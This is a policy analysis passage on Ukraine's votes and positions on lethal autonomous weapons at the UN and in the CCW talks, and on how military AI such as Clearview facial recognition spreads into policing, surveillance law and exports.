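The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records Ukraine voting in favour six months before the White Paper, and its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records Ukraine abstaining six months after it. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) does not list Ukraine as voting for, against or in abstention in the November 2025 vote of the committee, which handles disarmament and sends its texts to the full Assembly. For the final vote that December, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the states that opposed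 the text or abstained, and Ukraine is not among them.

None of these resolutions would have restricted Ukraine's drones. The 2023 text asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The 2024 text arranged two days of consultations in New York, open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls the 2025 text "modest" because it only urged states to finish preparing the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. A government waiting for a treaty could have voted for all three without limiting its own military.

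Ukraine's abstention may have an innocent explanation. The 2024 resolution created talks outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states had discussed autonomous weapons for a decade, and some governments may have feared that a second forum would weaken the first. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, which also feel threatened by Russia, abstained too. In November 2025, when the text no longer provided for separate talks, the Baltic states and Romania voted in favour, Poland abstained again, and Ukraine did not vote.

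Ukraine's delegation was present that day and voted on another resolution, about military AI in general, which Ukraine had co-sponsored. The United States voted against both texts, so deference to Washington is not a convincing explanation. The co-sponsored resolution set up the Geneva talks of June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing. Ukraine has thus helped to start a broad discussion of military AI while giving less support to the process most likely to produce a treaty on weapons. Its votes fall short of the White Paper's position but are far from Russia's outright opposition.

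### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch reports that the group's final text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The group removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable. Removing the references to design and development matters for a country like Ukraine, where developers make many of the choices that determine how a drone behaves.

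By then 76 states wanted to move to negotiations on a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Midway through the review conference in November, 98 states supported such an instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico but not Ukraine, led the push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

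The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. News organisations disagreed about whether this was progress. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) emphasises the target date, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that the effort had "run aground".

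The mandate leaves open most of what the White Paper asked for. States have yet to decide whether the rules will be binding, whether they will prohibit attacks on people, and who, if anyone, will check compliance. All 128 parties must agree to the result, so Russia can block it. Yet the ministry's argument assumes that Russia will accept no restrictions. If that is correct, there will be no strong treaty that includes Russia during the war, and the ministry's policy makes sense only as a plan for after it.

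The alternative is a treaty without Russia. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its parties can call a negotiating conference that no single state could prevent. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so if Ukraine joined, it would face the same disadvantage that the ministry feared from national law. Ukraine has already been in that position with the convention banning anti-personnel mines, which it joined and Russia did not. In June 2025 Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw from it.

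## Where does military AI reach civilian life?

The Geneva talks concern weapons, but much military AI is not a weapon and is also used outside the military. AI Justice Atlas' *Ukraine* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice, reports that Ukraine's prosecutors document Russian war crimes with software from Palantir, which also supplies the military. If a law exempts military AI, someone has to decide which uses the exemption covers.

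### An exemption that depends on purpose

The decision is easy for a drone's guidance module, which has no civilian user, but harder for a face-recognition program, which has many. A new user may need to change only the photographs the program searches. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) observe that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and they want oversight of military systems to depend on how a system behaves, not on what its makers intend. That approach may work for weapons, but it doesn't help with face recognition, because the program behaves the same way at a military checkpoint as in a metro station. The two uses differ in who is searching for whom, and why.

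The EU AI Act applies according to how a system is used. Petriv and Spesyvtseva, lawyers at the Ukrainian legal policy organisation CEDEM, point out in *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* that when a defence system is converted to civilian use, its new user must make it comply. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can also take on its developer's duties. A police force might then have to document training data that the army keeps secret.

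Suppose that an army in the EU buys a program to identify enemy soldiers from photographs, and other organisations later adopt it.

| User and purpose | Treatment under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| The army identifies enemy soldiers | Exempt |
| Police search recorded footage for a known suspect | High-risk; needs authorisation from a court or administrative authority |
| Police scan faces in the street live | Prohibited, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes; needs authorisation |
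| A shop looks for customers it has barred | High-risk, and subject to data protection law |
| A security service looks for a foreign spy | Exempt if the purpose is exclusively national security |

An exemption based on purpose is hard to apply to an agency with two jobs, such as Ukraine's Security Service (SBU), which catches spies and also investigates crimes. If the SBU searched the same cameras for both purposes, the Act would cover some searches and not others, and outsiders could rarely tell which. Such an exemption needs a record of each search and an independent body that can read it.

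### Facial recognition in Ukraine

None of this binds Ukraine yet, and its police already use a tool from the American company Clearview AI that first entered the country through the defence ministry. Clearview has collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, and it sold searches of this collection to American police forces before the war. Bergengruen reports in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, demonstrated the tool to Ukrainian defence officials in early March 2022. Two weeks later he was training 85 members of the National Police.

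By November 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using Clearview, free of charge. They had run at least 350,000 searches and identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Border guards and police used it to look for infiltrators at checkpoints, and prosecutors used it to identify members of a pro-Russian militia in Crimea. The State Bureau of Investigation also used it in cases unrelated to the war, such as identifying drug dealers. Its head of IT called Clearview "an integral part of our work". In April 2023 Fedorov, then digital minister, proposed extending its use to customs and banking. His ministry presented its roadmap for civilian AI six months later. Investigators were still using Clearview in June 2026, according to AI Justice Atlas.

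The best argument for Clearview is that Crimean prosecutors used it to find 198 Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken from orphanages and shelters. They matched the children's faces with family photographs on Russian social media. The AI Act allows police to search for missing children, but it prohibits systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and Clearview built its database that way. It is less clear whether an officer who only searches such a database breaks the rule. Adopting the Act could therefore deprive Ukraine of a valuable tool. Keeping Clearview may also complicate Ukraine's accession to the EU, since Austria, France, Greece and Italy have found it illegal under existing law.

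Ukraine's street cameras began as a civilian system, and many could recognise faces before the full-scale invasion. CEDEM's *Cameras with facial recognition on city streets. Is it legal?* (2021) counted about 19,000 cameras that police could access, more than 2,000 of them with AI analysis. UNN's *More than 7,000 cameras that can recognize cars and drivers* reports that the regional systems had more than 50,600 cameras by the end of 2023, of which 7,191 could recognise faces, number plates or vehicles. The war has expanded the system, but there is no public evidence that Ukraine has connected Clearview to it.

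Before the war, police and the SBU in Lviv used the cameras to run 450 searches for people and found only 18. CEDEM also calculated that a system that wrongly flags 8% of the 50,000 people it scans in a day would flag 4,000 innocent passengers. A false match in the metro can lead to an arrest, whereas a soldier who misidentifies a dead Russian may cause a stranger's family distress.

Ukrainian law does little to control these searches. The police law lets officers use automatic cameras and software that analyses the footage, and requires only a clearly defined purpose, according to Anna Lyudva, a lawyer at the NGO Digital Security Lab (Lyudva (2026), in *Право на приватність*). Other laws let investigators and the SBU watch particular people, in some cases with a court's permission. Nobody tells those people afterwards, and no independent body checks what the agencies do. The human rights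 ombudsman supervises data protection but can't impose fines. In 2026 the Verkhovna Rada's Research Service found similar gaps in the rules on biometric data, including those on who may see it, for what purposes and for how long.

The agencies have internal checks. A deputy minister said in Ukrinform's *National Police has access to almost 60,000 video surveillance cameras* that the interior ministry inspects employees' use of the cameras at random every day. Ton-That told The Record that administrators in each Ukrainian agency can audit Clearview searches and remove users. These checks are more likely to catch an officer who looks up a former partner than an agency that has given itself too much power.

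Weak control is also a military risk. CEDEM describes a man who tried to bomb the car of Kyrylo Budanov, then an officer in Ukraine's military intelligence. The attacker had found the car through a city camera database, with help from a relative in the police.

### The video monitoring bill

In February 2024 seven members of parliament from the governing party registered bill 11031, which would create a single national video monitoring system. The Cairo Review attributes the proposal to the interior ministry. The bill was formally the members' own, but the ministry lobbied for it, and Biometric Update's *Ukraine prepares law to unify its biometric surveillance systems* reports that a deputy interior minister, Leonid Tymchenko, presented it to the media. Tymchenko was also one of the first Ukrainian officials to try Clearview.

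The ministry would own the system. Cameras in all public places could record sound as well as pictures, and AI would use the population, tax and vehicle registers to identify people. The Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Security with Several “Buts”* adds that the ministry could keep the data for 15 years or set a different period. People could ask to see their data but not to have it deleted.

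Critics objected to both the bill's aim and its drafting. The Agency, a Ukrainian think tank, argued that the bill never explained how more cameras would improve security against Russia. Parliament's digital committee noted that it did not specify why the state would store the data or when it would delete them. The committee on European integration found that the bill conflicted with the aims of Ukraine's association agreement with the EU. A lawyer quoted in UNN's *Lawyer on the draft law on video monitoring* called the proposed control "essentially totalitarian", a prediction about how officials would use the system. Lyudva makes the narrower and more easily verified criticism that the bill gave national and local authorities very wide discretion, with nobody to check that they followed the law.

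The ombudsman's office does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill, but it had criticised the existing cameras. CEDEM cites a report in which the ombudsman found numerous violations, including failures to tell people that a system was collecting their data. The current ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, supports stronger privacy law in general and welcomed parliament's first vote for a new data protection act in November 2024 (Омбудсман України (2024)).

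The video bill was probably withdrawn, although the evidence conflicts. AI Justice Atlas dates the withdrawal to 3 September 2025, but the same paragraph describes the bill as still under consideration in June 2026. The withdrawal is more credible because it has an exact date, and the other statement could easily be left over from an earlier version. Lyudva discusses the bill as of November 2025 without mentioning a withdrawal, but she also overlooks parliament's 2024 vote on data protection, so this omission is weak evidence that the bill survived.

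The ministry has continued to connect cameras even without the bill, and had joined more than 8,000 to a single platform by the end of 2023. Denys Shmyhal, then prime minister, gave the same figure in UNN's *Protection from crime* and said the country was changing its security standards in civilian life, which he called "a wartime need that will remain after the war is over". Parliament's plan for 2026 also includes a law on biometric records, which could limit the system or give it a firmer legal basis.

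### Do civilian principles restrain the military?

The Cairo Review's essay is one of the few works to discuss Ukraine's civilian AI rules and its military AI together, and is mostly favourable. It praises Ukraine for drawing up a roadmap during a war, consulting civil society and testing HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's human rights assessment. It concludes that a democracy can innovate under attack without giving up its values. It rejects a ban on military AI as unrealistic, because Russia would not stop.

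The essay warns that tools for battlefield intelligence could later be used to watch dissidents, journalists or minorities, especially if governments weaken the rules in the name of national security. Ukraine also hopes to export its technology, possibly to countries with weaker laws. The Cairo Review therefore recommends export licences, checks on how buyers use the technology, and a stronger role for civil society watchdogs during and after the war. It also calls for military test sites where outsiders can evaluate systems before deployment.

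The Cairo Review essay acknowledges that the roadmap does not regulate military AI, but says its principles show "a national ethos of responsible innovation". This ethos could spread to military AI, since the same ministry wrote the civilian rules and helped to found Brave1. There is little evidence that it has. The essay's main example is that developers keep a human in the loop, though it attributes this partly to military pragmatism and says the war is putting the practice under pressure. Its other example, HUDERIA, was not designed for weapons.

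Facial recognition is a better test, because the police are civilians and the principles apply to them. Four months after the digital ministry presented its roadmap, the interior ministry's allies in parliament introduced a bill to store biometric data for up to 15 years. If voluntary principles did not restrain the interior ministry, there is little reason to expect them to restrain the army, which they do not cover.

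The essay's warning is better founded, since by 2023 the use of Clearview had spread from identifying enemy soldiers to drug cases. That is still far from political repression, and The Cairo Review's examples of repression come from Ethiopia and Myanmar. Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at Digital Security Lab, feared in 2023 that the authorities could turn such tools on activists, and privacy advocates told Bergengruen that officials were reluctant to explain how long they kept the data. Watchdogs would need legal rights to do the job the essay gives them.

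### Exports and battlefield data

Ukraine is sharing its military technology while the war continues. In July 2026 it signed its ninth "Drone Deal", with Denmark, after agreements with Estonia, the Netherlands and other allies (Savić (2026), in *Ukraine and Denmark Sign Drone Deal*). A Ukrainian law of 2003 already requires state permission to export military and dual-use goods, including software and technology, so the licences that The Cairo Review recommends exist in some form. They work better for drones, which inspectors can count, than for AI models, which a buyer can copy or retrain for another purpose without anyone noticing. The risk of misuse is fairly low with Denmark, which has strong courts and must apply the EU AI Act to civilian uses, but it would be higher with a government that wanted to use the same software to track its opponents.

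Data are even harder to control. Since March 2026 allies have been able to train AI models on Ukrainian battlefield data. Ukraine has good reasons to allow this, as it may get better weapons in return. But war footage also shows civilians, their homes and the wounded, and removing one person's image from a trained model is very difficult. Ukraine's 2010 data protection law has no procedure for surveillance data, according to Lyudva. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that a state may pass intercepted communications to foreign services only if the recipient offers minimum safeguards. The same principle could reasonably apply to footage of identifiable people.

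Foreign companies stand to gain reputation as well as data from the war. Ton-That expects Clearview's use in Ukraine to convince the company's critics. Clearview's collection of images also grew to 40 billion during the first 20 months of the war. Within weeks of the invasion, Privacy International's *The Clearview/Ukraine partnership* (2022) objected that surveillance companies were exploiting the war to improve their image. Ukraine's officials could answer that they needed help and Clearview offered it for free. That was a fair reason to accept the offer in March 2022, but it is a weaker reason for still having no specific legislation on the arrangement four years later.

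The Order of Malta, a Catholic humanitarian order with its own diplomats, raised a similar concern at a conference its embassy held in Kyiv on 2 July 2026. *Order of Malta Calls for Human-Centered AI to Support Ukraine's Recovery* (Makarevych, 2026) reports the order's warning that Ukraine should not become a testing ground for AI. The conference covered humanitarian uses such as mine clearance, health care and damage assessment, so the warning was not mainly about weapons. Most of these uses fall under Ukraine's civilian AI policy, which still lets developers choose whether to assess how their products affect human rights.
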